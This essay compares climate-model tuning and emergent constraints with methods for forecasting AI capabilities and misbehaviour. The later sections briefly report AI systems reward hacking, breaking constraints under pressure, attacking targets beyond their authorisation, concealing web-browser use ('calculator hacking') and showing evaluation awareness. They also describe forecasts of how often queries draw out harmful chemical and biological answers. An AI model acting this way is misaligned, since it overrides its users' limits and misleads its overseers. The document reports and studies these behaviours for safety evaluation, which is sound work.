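*A Caveat Note on Tuning in the Development of Coupled Climate Models* observes that modelling centres generally don't document their tuning or make it reproducible. Hourdin and colleagues suspect that some modellers regard tuning as tinkering that doesn't belong in a scientific paper, and that others fear giving arguments to people who reject climate projections. They asked every centre in CMIP6 to publish a description of its tuning alongside its data. Most of what they asked for has a counterpart in AI development.

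| What climate modellers should report | What an AI developer would report |
|---|---|
| The observations they used as targets | The kinds of test that guided training, and the results staff saw along the way |
| The tuning at each stage, from single formula to complete model | The separate effects of training, written instructions and added filters |
| Whether past warming influenced any decision | Whether training data included test questions, answers or close variants |
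| Parameters that they had to push to their limits | Unsafe behaviour that repeated training failed to remove, or that returned in another form |
| Results from versions that differ only in tuning | Results from before and after safety training |

The last row may be the most useful. RealClimate has urged centres to submit alternative tunings so that the ensemble represents more of the uncertainty. An AI developer could likewise give outside evaluators several versions trained with different safety methods. If all the versions did equally well on the familiar tests but behaved differently on new ones, the evaluators would know that the familiar tests could not distinguish between them. Developers would also need to state how many versions they tested before choosing one, since the best of 20 scores should be interpreted differently from a single score.

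Full publication would create a new problem, because test questions on the public internet can end up in the next system's training data. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published tests and adding marker text so that developers can filter them out of training data. A developer could publish the categories and methods of its tests while an outside body kept the questions private. That body would also need to limit its feedback after each attempt, because a developer that received detailed results every week could adjust its system to the hidden test almost as easily as to a public one.

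## How do emergent constraints narrow a future that cannot be observed?

Modellers use observations to adjust a model while they build it, and researchers can use them afterwards to judge which projections deserve more trust. A model's overall match with today's climate is a poor guide to that, so researchers look for an emergent constraint, a relation that holds across many models between something observable now and something in the future. They then measure the observable quantity in the real world and use the relation to narrow the projection.

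### From a correlation to a narrower range

As an invented example, suppose 16 models have climate sensitivities that average 3.3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Researchers first look for a quantity that satellites can measure today and that differs between models. They might choose the seasonal loss of low cloud, which is how many percentage points low cloud cover shrinks for each degree the tropical sea warms between winter and summer. In the models, this loss averages 2.0 points per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

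The researchers then plot each model as a dot, with its cloud loss on the horizontal axis and its climate sensitivity on the vertical. Suppose the correlation is 0.7, so models that lose more cloud in summer tend to warm more in the long run. The researchers also need a physical reason to expect this. Perhaps dry air mixes into low clouds and thins them in both a warm season and a warm century, and the dark ocean underneath then absorbs more sunlight. They then measure the cloud loss on the real planet and read the matching climate sensitivity off a line through the dots.

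Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) set out the standard calculation in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*. The line is

predicted sensitivity = a + b × x

where x is the observable quantity, a is the intercept and b is the slope. The slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, which here is 0.7 × 0.9 / 0.7, or 0.9 degrees per point. If satellites measure a loss of 1.5 points, half a point less than the models' average, the central estimate falls by 0.45 degrees, from 3.3 to 2.85.

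The models don't lie exactly on the line. Their scatter around it, s², is the sum of the squared misses divided by M − 2, where M is the number of models. The variance of a prediction for one new case is

s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − average x)² / Σ(xₘ − average x)²]

where xₘ is the value in each model. The 1 in the brackets stands for the scatter itself. The second term allows for error in the height of the line, and the third for error in its slope, which matters more when the measurement lies far from the models' average. With 16 models and a measurement of 1.5 points, the last two terms widen the error by only about 5%, so the rest of the example ignores them.

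If the measurement is perfect, the remaining spread is 0.9 × √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.64 degrees. A real measurement has its own error, which the slope converts into degrees of warming. If that error is 0.35 points, half the models' spread in cloud loss, it contributes 0.9 × 0.35, or about 0.32 degrees. The total spread is then √(0.64² + 0.32²), or about 0.72 degrees.

| Correlation across models | Spread left by a perfect measurement | Spread left if the error is half the models' spread |
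|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.86 degrees | 0.87 degrees |
| 0.5 | 0.78 degrees | 0.81 degrees |
| 0.7 | 0.64 degrees | 0.72 degrees |
| 0.9 | 0.39 degrees | 0.56 degrees |

At a correlation of 0.7, even a perfect measurement removes less than a third of the spread. If the measurement error were as large as the models' spread in cloud loss, the calculation would again give 0.9 degrees, whatever the correlation. All these figures depend on the real planet following the same relation as the models.

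### Snow, the strongest case

Melting snow adds to warming by exposing darker ground. Climate scientists call this the snow albedo feedback, where albedo is the share of sunlight a surface reflects. Hall and Qu (2006) compared this feedback across 17 models in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*.

Hall and Qu split the feedback into two factors. The first is how much the ground darkens per degree of warming. The second is how much that darkening changes the sunlight the whole planet reflects, after the atmosphere has absorbed or scattered some of it. Most models agreed on the second factor to within 10% but differed threefold on the first, so Hall and Qu focused on the first.

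For each model, they divided the fall in albedo over northern land from April to May by the rise in temperature between the same months. They then calculated the same ratio for the change in April conditions between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries. The seasonal ratio explained 92% of the variance in the long-term ratio (a correlation of 0.96). The slope was also close to one, so each model's seasonal ratio nearly equaled its long-term ratio. With a correlation this high, a perfect measurement of the real seasonal ratio would remove more than 70% of the spread in the long-term ratio.

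Snow responds to warmth quickly, so it melts in much the same way whether the warmth comes from the approach of summer or from a century of rising carbon dioxide. Hall and Qu could observe nearly 20 seasonal cycles in the satellite record. The feedback came very close to the observed range in three models, was too weak in eleven and was too strong in three.

The albedo measurements are the weak point, because the satellites observed one visible wavelength band and scientists had to infer the albedo at other wavelengths. Hall and Qu thought the true uncertainty might be somewhat larger than their statistical estimate. But the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellites had overstated the drop in albedo from April to May by a factor of two.

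Their early results also suggested a cause for the models' errors, because models that gave deep snow too low an albedo tended to have a weak feedback. Modellers could check and correct the albedo value. *Using models and satellite observations to evaluate the strength of snow albedo* (Fletcher, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) still describes the seasonal cycle as a good predictor of the long-term feedback.

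This success covers only one feedback and does little to resolve the disagreement about global climate sensitivity, most of which comes from clouds. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) lists constraints that use seasonal changes in clouds, snow and carbon dioxide, based on the idea that the same physical processes govern both seasonal and long-term change. That idea holds better for some quantities than for others. For the seasonal cycle of surface temperature as a whole, *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein, 2017) reports correlations with climate sensitivity of 0.4 in the first CMIP generation, −0.36 in CMIP3 and 0.35 in CMIP5. Temperature depends on ocean circulation and other processes that take much longer than a season, so seasonal changes may reveal little about them.

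### Year-to-year temperature, a contested case

In *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018) sought to constrain climate sensitivity itself. They used the fluctuations around the long-term warming rather than the warming, which models with high and low sensitivities can both reproduce. Just as a weight on a weak spring moves further when pushed and takes longer to settle, a planet whose feedbacks pull its temperature back only weakly should have larger and longer-lasting temperature fluctuations.

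To make this exact, Cox and colleagues took the simple energy equation, c × (rate of warming) = F − λT, and replaced the steady forcing F with random pushes of standard deviation σ_Q. The solution gives two results:

variance of temperature = σ_Q² / (2λc)

−ln α = λ/c

where α is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. Dividing the first by the second cancels the heat capacity c, which differs between models. The square root of the result is their measure of variability, Ψ:

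Ψ = (standard deviation of temperature) / √(−ln α) = σ_Q / (√2 × λ)

Climate sensitivity is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by λ, so it should rise in proportion to Ψ. For example, if two planets' temperatures both have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, but α is 0.4 on one and 0.6 on the other, their values of Ψ are about 0.104 and 0.140. At the slope of 12.2 that Cox and colleagues expected, the second planet's climate sensitivity would be about 0.4 degrees higher.

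They calculated Ψ for 16 CMIP5 models and for the observed record from 1880 to 2016, after removing a straight-line trend from each 55-year stretch. The models gave a slope of 12.1, very close to the value predicted by theory. The observed Ψ implied a climate sensitivity of 2.8 degrees, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 and a probability under 1% of a value above 4.5. The IPCC's 66% range at the time was much wider, at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, and had been for most of 25 years.

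Cox and colleagues had checked some of their choices. Using all 39 available runs, instead of one model version from each centre, gave a very similar answer. Changing the length of the 55-year window hardly moved the central estimate but did affect the range, which was narrowest at 55 years.

Critics replied within months. *Climate constraint reflects forced signal* argues that Ψ mainly measures the response to outside influences, such as volcanic eruptions and changes in pollution, whose effects on temperature remain after subtracting a straight line. The reply adds that the result depends on which models the analyst includes, and that it was premature to rule out a high climate sensitivity.

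*The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints* (Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2021) reviews the debate and reports that other critics found the answer also depended on the length of record and on how analysts isolated the natural fluctuations. Another group showed that the straight-line relation between Ψ and sensitivity no longer holds when the simple equation includes a deep ocean. Cox and colleagues had acknowledged that a single heat capacity represents the ocean poorly over long periods, but thought it adequate for short fluctuations.

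Part of the idea may hold despite these objections. Sanderson and colleagues see reasonable evidence that variability and sensitivity are related in CMIP5 control runs, where nothing outside the climate changes. But there is no control run of the real planet, and its one short record, full of eruptions and pollution, may not reveal the variability that the theory requires. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) similarly notes that the theorem behind the method applies to a system in equilibrium, whereas the historical climate was changing under outside forcing.

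*A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science* (2026) tries to give emergent constraints a theoretical basis using linear response theory, which describes how a system reacts to small disturbances. It treats the usual constraints based on change or variability as special cases of a broader class. With a better theory, researchers could work out which relations to expect before looking at any models.

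### Chance correlations and a new generation of models

Researchers who look through enough quantities will find some that correlate with climate sensitivity by chance. With 16 independent models, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation stronger than 0.7, in either direction, about once in 400 tries. Someone who tests 40,000 unrelated quantities should expect about 100 such correlations.

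Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014) deliberately ran such a search in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*. They took 48 variables from 28 CMIP5 models and divided them by latitude, height and season, which gave 41,741 quantities. At first, more of these correlated strongly with climate sensitivity than random numbers would have. But this comparison treated the 28 models as independent, when some were closely related. Accidental matches are more common when there are fewer independent models. Once they corrected for this, chance could explain all the correlations.

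Some of the correlations might still have been real, but researchers couldn't identify them from statistics alone. An ordinary significance test is enough when researchers start with a physical explanation and test the one correlation it implies, but it is misleading when they search for correlations first and explain them afterwards.

In 2017, Caldwell and colleagues tested whether 19 published constraints on climate sensitivity worked for the reasons their inventors had given. They split each correlation into contributions from different feedbacks and regions. If a constraint was supposed to work through tropical low clouds, for example, most of its correlation should have come from those clouds. The explanation held up for four of the 19. Six others looked doubtful because the correlation came from unexpected sources or disappeared in another set of models, and another six had no testable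 explanation.

One of the doubtful constraints used the Southern Hemisphere's energy balance. Its proponents attributed the correlation to clouds over the Southern Ocean, but other researchers later found that subtropical clouds contributed just as much to it in CMIP3. The correlation almost vanished in CMIP5.

CMIP6 provided a broader test because researchers had published their constraints before its results existed. Schlund and colleagues recalculated 11 of them, and the table lists six.

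| What researchers measured | Variance in sensitivity explained, CMIP5 | Variance in sensitivity explained, CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year temperature variability (Cox and colleagues) | 31% | 1% |
| Mixing of air in the lower tropical atmosphere | 41% | 16% |
| Response of tropical low-cloud reflectivity to sea temperature | 38% | 12% |
| Error in simulated rainfall over the south-eastern tropical Pacific | 33% | Under 1% |
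| Difference in cloud cover between the tropics and southern mid-latitudes | 38% | 18% |
| Seasonal response of low cloud cover to sea temperature | 5% | 62% |

On average across all 11 constraints, the 66% range for climate sensitivity was 51% wider in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, and the best estimate was 12% higher. Eight of the constraints were statistically significant in CMIP5 and five in CMIP6. Five is still more than chance would produce. However, a constraint that explains 16% of the variance narrows the spread by only about 8%, even with a perfect measurement.

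The constraint in the last row improved, though nobody fully understands why. It explained 38% of the variance in most of the CMIP5 models its inventors had used, but only 5% after Schlund and colleagues added 11 others from the same generation. Because the result depends so heavily on which models are included, the improvement deserves caution.

Some of the weaker constraints may have been chance correlations from the start, but the models also changed between CMIP5 and CMIP6. In CMIP5, much of the disagreement about sensitivity came from subtropical clouds, which many of the constraints targeted. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean also caused some of the disagreement, so a measurement of subtropical clouds explained less of the total. That measurement might still be a good guide to how subtropical clouds will respond, so Schlund and colleagues recommend treating such constraints as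 evidence about the process they measure.

### When every model shares the same error

A correlation can be statistically solid, have a plausible explanation and still lead to the wrong answer. Sanderson and colleagues show this with two very simple climate models. One has a single ocean layer that warms within a decade or two, and the other adds a deep layer that takes centuries. They ran 50 versions of each with different parameter values, raising the forcing for 140 years and then holding it steady for another 140.

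Warming after 70 years strongly predicted warming after 280 years in the single-layer versions, but predicted it much less well in the versions with a deep ocean, because early warming does not show how much heat the deep ocean has yet to absorb. A researcher who had only the single-layer versions would see a close relationship with a sensible explanation, and would have no sign that anything was missing.

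The round numbers from earlier sections show how large the error could be. Suppose the real planet has a feedback strength of 1.3 W/m² per degree, and its deep ocean takes up another 0.8 W/m² per degree while the forcing rises. When carbon dioxide has quadrupled, the forcing is 7.8 W/m² and the planet has warmed by about 7.8/2.1, or 3.7 degrees. It will eventually warm by 7.8/1.3, or 6 degrees. A model without a deep ocean can match the 3.7 degrees only if its feedback strength is 2.1, and it will then stop warming at 3.7. A thousand versions of this model, combined with a perfect measurement of warming so far, would give a final figure close to 3.7 degrees with almost no uncertainty.

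In a similar case with real models, researchers found observable quantities that strongly correlated with climate sensitivity across thousands of versions of a single model, but the relations gave inaccurate results for models from other centres. An ensemble from many centres can have the same weakness if the centres all use similar formulas. For example, many CMIP5 models assumed similar effects of temperature on the release of carbon from soil, which partly explains the very strong correlation behind a well-known constraint on tropical carbon. A strong correlation may therefore be a sign that the models are too alike.

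The risk depends on how much the observed change has in common with the future change it is used to predict. If researchers use past warming to project further warming under steadily rising forcing, both depend on the same combination of processes, and many errors will affect them equally. If they use seasonal or year-to-year changes to project a century of warming, they rely on the models to connect two different kinds of change, which leaves more room for a shared error. Snow is a favourable case because physicists have good reason to think the connection is real.

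The standard calculation does not account for any of this. In *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, Williamson and Sansom (2019) argue that its statistical assumptions are hard to defend and that it understates uncertainty. They propose adding an allowance that depends on how far researchers trust the physical argument. The size of the allowance is a judgement, but leaving it out is equivalent to setting it to zero. In the invented cloud example, if the researchers think the real planet could lie about 0.5 degrees off the models' line, the remaining spread rises from 0.72 to √(0.72² + 0.5²), or about 0.88 degrees, which is close to the original 0.9.

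### Telling a sound constraint from an accident

These cases show that a constraint should have a physical mechanism, hold in models its inventors did not use, and rest on independent evidence.

The proposed mechanism should be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. "Clouds affect warming" would fit almost any correlation. If the claim is that a certain kind of cloud in a certain region causes the relation, others can check it. This is easier for a single feedback than for climate sensitivity, which combines many processes.

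An emergent constraint needs a plausible physical explanation even if it holds in a new generation of models. The constraint based on cloud cover in the tropics and southern mid-latitudes came from CMIP3 and remained statistically significant in both CMIP5 and CMIP6. Yet Caldwell and colleagues consider its explanation dubious, because large-scale winds also determine where clouds form. The constraint based on mixing in the lower atmosphere has a better explanation but weakened considerably in CMIP6. Both are less convincing than a constraint that has a sound explanation and holds in new models. New models also reuse code from old ones, so a relation can persist for several generations because of a shared error.

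Publishing a constraint can make it impossible to test again. If modellers adjust their next versions to match the measurement, the models will no longer differ in that quantity, leaving no correlation to examine. Century-long warming has already become less useful as a constraint because modellers expect their models to reproduce it. Warming since about 1975 is more useful because the cooling effect of pollution changed little over most of that time. Across CMIP6 models, this shorter record is evidence against transient climate responses of 2.3 degrees or more. The correlation between recent warming and transient response is weaker in CMIP5, and recent warming constrains climate sensitivity less because sensitivity also depends on slower processes.

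The measurement needs to be independent as well as the models. Researchers should ask whether modellers have already tuned their models to the measurement, and whether the models represent the relevant process in different ways. They can also compare constraints that have different weaknesses. Several constraints based on cloud processes originally pointed to a climate sensitivity near 4 degrees, while Cox and colleagues obtained 2.8 from temperature variability. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the cloud-based estimates may be off because the models explore too few kinds of cloud feedback, and the variability estimate because the historical record is too short and too disturbed. Averaging the two results would give about 3.4 degrees without examining either possible fault.

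## Can measurements on today's AI systems constrain untested ones?

An emergent constraint for AI would link an easy measurement, such as a score on a short test, to a behaviour that appears only in stronger AI systems or only across billions of uses. Researchers already have several methods roughly like this. Most predict skill, but since 2025 a few have predicted misbehaviour.

### From training loss to test scores

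The oldest method predicts training loss, which measures how badly an AI system guesses the next word or word fragment in a text. Loss falls smoothly as developers build larger systems and train them on more text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) credits Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) with the most widely used formula for this relation, called a scaling law:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the system), D is the number of word fragments in the training text, and e is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Developers fit the constants on small systems, then use the formula to plan a large one.

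Training a system with N parameters on D word fragments takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ for a billion parameters and 20 billion fragments. Within one family of systems, researchers often use a shorter formula, L = h + c/C^γ, where L is the loss and C is the number of operations. In an invented example, h is 1.7, γ is 0.1, and the second term is 1.0 at 10²⁰ operations. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks that term by about a fifth, so at 10²³ operations it is 0.5 and the loss has fallen from 2.7 to 2.2.

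A low loss is not dangerous in itself, so a risk analyst needs a second relation, from loss to ability, which is much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss does correspond to ability as long as the training data stay the same. An outsider comparing several companies' products can't hold the data constant, as a developer can within one family of systems.

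The gap in computing power between the measured systems and the untested one also matters. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a test that used systems trained with less computing power to predict the one trained with the most. The forecasts were useful only if the first group included systems within about a factor of 100 of the target's computing power.

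Small systems are least informative about tasks on which they all score near zero, because their scores show no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by giving the systems help. In one version, they show a system part of the worked solution and increase the share in steps. Accuracy rises smoothly as the share grows, even for systems that fail without help. Systems trained with 9 × 10¹⁸ operations or more scored above 7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when they could see half the words of the solution. Without help, systems in the same family stayed near zero until about 10²² operations.

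Extra help and extra computing power had similar effects, so van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one S-shaped curve to both and took its value at zero help. For their longest forecast, the help came from a stronger system that had seen the solution and influenced each word of the answer. From systems trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the accuracy of one trained with 10²³ to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same systems gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several families and three benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

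The method uses help as a stand-in for scale, much as the snow constraint uses spring warming as a stand-in for a century of warming. The forecast depends on a given amount of help continuing to match the same increase in scale beyond the range of the data. The method also needs a worked solution or a stronger system to supply the help. The main results leave out benchmarks on which every system in a family scored zero without help, because there was nothing to predict, so they don't test the method on dangerous abilities that no system has yet shown.

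### Placing many systems on shared axes

Most researchers can't afford to train a family of systems. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 public systems from 21 families. They collected each system's scores on eight standard tests and looked for a few underlying axes that would account for the differences between systems. One axis, which amounts to general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second for reasoning and a third for programming brought the total to about 97%.

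Two equations connect these axes to computing power and to a harder task:

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

log-odds of error on the harder task ≈ β·S + α

S is a system's position on the three axes. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same computing power than others. β and α are the same for every family, so data from all 77 systems can help estimate them.

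The log-odds in the second equation explain why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose each equal step along the axes multiplies the odds of success by about 3.1. If one system succeeds 2% of the time, a system one step further along will succeed 6% of the time, and systems two, three and four steps along will succeed 17%, 38% and 66% of the time. Someone who tested only the first and last systems would see a jump from 2% to 66%.

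Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to the 47 systems that had used no more computing power than Llama-2 7B, a small system from Meta, and predicted the other 30. Their predictions were much better than forecasts from computing power alone on four tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of clearly weaker systems. They published their formulas in May 2024, and by September the predictions had held up on 20 newer systems, including one with 405 billion parameters.

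The method has passed a test on later systems, which many climate constraints failed, but the explanation for why it works is weaker. Programming skill plausibly helps an agent, and the fitted weights are consistent with this, but the axes come from a statistical summary of whichever tests people had chosen. The method also requires the new system's own scores on the simple tests, so it can predict a difficult measurement from easy ones only after somebody has built the system.

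Forecasting the performance of a system that doesn't exist yet requires another step. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first used release dates to predict a general rating based on which systems' answers people prefer, then used that rating to predict benchmark scores. They forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, and agents with little special preparation would solve 54%. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it ignored the recent practice of letting systems reason for longer.

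The best reported score in February 2026 was 80.9%, so the forecast was six points too high, which is respectable for a forecast made a year ahead. But OpenAI's audit found faulty problems and remembered answers, so neither number measures exactly how well agents could program.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, checked how long such relations last. For each level of computing power, they estimated a limit that only 2% of systems scored above, then counted how many systems from the next few months exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of 2%. On difficult mathematics, more of the newer systems than expected exceeded the old limit, at least in the earliest comparison, and the limit kept rising. They compared only systems within the earlier range of computing power,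 so they tested whether the relations hold over time, not at larger scale. Even so, a formula that works for general knowledge may go out of date within months for a skill that developers are working hard to improve.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some dangerous behaviour can occur without a more capable system. If a system gives a harmful answer once in ten million conversations, its developer will probably never see it in testing, but users may encounter it every day. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

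Jones and colleagues start from the fact that an AI system's answers to the same query can vary. A query that the system refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. They call the chance that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability, p, and measure it for every query in a test. The largest values matter most, because a few unusually effective queries carry much of the risk. According to extreme value theory, under fairly general conditions, −log p for the most effective query should fall as a power of the number of queries. They fit this relation to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

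In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by 0.75. A tester would see the first two rows and forecast the rest.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the most effective one | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.00 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's systems with queries that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the sampled queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

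The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% were off by no more than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small, but a single forecast would be of limited help to a developer who needs to know whether a failure will happen once or a thousand times.

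This method has a better theoretical basis than the others, because extreme-value statistics also work for floods and insurance claims. However, it assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test the method when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the system. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million.

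Later researchers have found a way to measure the small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a system's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampling answers from that version, and correcting for the alteration. Suppose a harmful answer has a chance of 1 in 100,000 in the original and 1 in 10 in the unsafe version. A thousand answers from the original would probably include no harmful ones. A thousand from the unsafe version would include about 100, and counting each as 1/10,000 of an answer recovers the original rate. Each estimate covers only one query, so the method still doesn't show which queries people will send.

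### Predicting misbehaviour before a release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports the most thorough test of a misbehaviour forecast so far. The researchers took real conversations with an older system, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new system then wrote the next reply, and another AI system checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies was the forecast for the new system after release. Because the conversations were real, evaluation awareness was nearly as rare as in ordinary use.

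Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although the forecasts included an improvement they made to the method after the system's release. They also made forecasts for earlier systems in hindsight. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types of forbidden content they could compare, they were right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts.

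Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are probably always much more common than others, so even a forecast that missed the changes between systems could have a high correlation. Assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous system was about as accurate overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially.

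The largest error was for a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the system uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the error to differences between the environment in which they generated the replies and the one that serves real users. They suspect these differences arose mainly because they generated the replies with a separate software pipeline, a problem they say they have since corrected. With a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

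Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. When the team replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation becomes less precise for very rare events. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, while a billion real conversations would include about 100. The simulation and the tail method therefore suit different risks, and neither yet covers a rare failure that becomes common with a new kind of use.

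### Whether misbehaviour follows a trend

Forecasts across larger jumps in scale depend on misbehaviour changing steadily as systems grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring this separately for each risk, using the effort (such as the amount of safety training) needed to bring that kind of misbehaviour below a fixed rate. If the effort grows as N^α, where N is the size of the system, safety gets relatively easier with scale when α is below 1 and harder when it is above 1.

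In a small study of Qwen2.5 systems from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale found an exponent of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky statements about what the system would do. Canale estimated 0.89 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but that estimate is too uncertain to classify. These are first measurements, made by one author on open systems with one training method, and Canale makes no claim about the strongest systems.

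Canale also proves that if the total effort is a sum of several power laws, a fit on small systems will underestimate the exponent for large ones. For example, if the effort is N^0.5 + 0.01 × N^1.5, it closely resembles a single power law with an exponent of 0.54 between sizes 1 and 10. Extending that law to size 10,000 gives an effort of about 140, but the true value is 10,100. The second term would be hard to notice in the small systems because it contributes only 1% of the effort at size 1.

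A trend can also reverse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) measures how a training method affects reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In systems with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters, no run showed a reduction, and reward hacking increased by 23% on average. On another kind of misbehaviour, the same training worked better at the larger size. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares small and large systems under pressure to meet a performance target. The larger system was less safe in one model family and safer in another. One proposed explanation is that a more capable system is better both at finding an unsafe shortcut and at recognising why it shouldn't take it.

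Developers can also break a trend on purpose. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a system goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and its successor, Astra, never did. Extrapolating from earlier systems would not have predicted that drop. OpenAI designed the evaluation and knew which behaviour it wanted to remove, so Astra's result is weaker evidence about other situations, just as a climate model's match with past warming is weaker evidence if the model was tuned.

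Skill usually improves with scale because developers want it to, and almost everything they do helps improve it. Misbehaviour depends both on growing ability, which can increase it, and on whatever corrections the developer makes to reduce it, so there is less reason to expect it to follow one smooth curve.

### The cyber trend, revised twice

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks AI systems' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, the figure AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives for the fastest-moving areas. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

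Two more systems, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, leaves open whether they are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

AISI checked the February estimate by leaving out one system at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check was reasonable and showed that no single system had produced the result. But it used only existing systems, so it could not show whether the next ones would follow the same trend. Climate scientists who treated the CMIP5 range as a limit had the same problem when the CMIP6 results came out.

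Other estimates were similar. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. All three estimates rely on METR's method of measuring a task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it, so their agreement does little to support the method.

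The size of the latest jump is hard to judge because AISI's tests include too few difficult tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments that the system reads or writes) so it can compare new systems with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

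That limit holds back newer systems more, because they make better use of a large allowance. A fixed test set-up therefore understates the newest systems' abilities most, and would tend to make the trend look flatter than it is. Changing the set-up for each system would measure each one more fairly but make them harder to compare. A system can also change while keeping its name. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no system had completed before.

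### One system, two scores

The same difficulty appeared in an extreme form on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later systems. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and in September Astra scored 62.7%.

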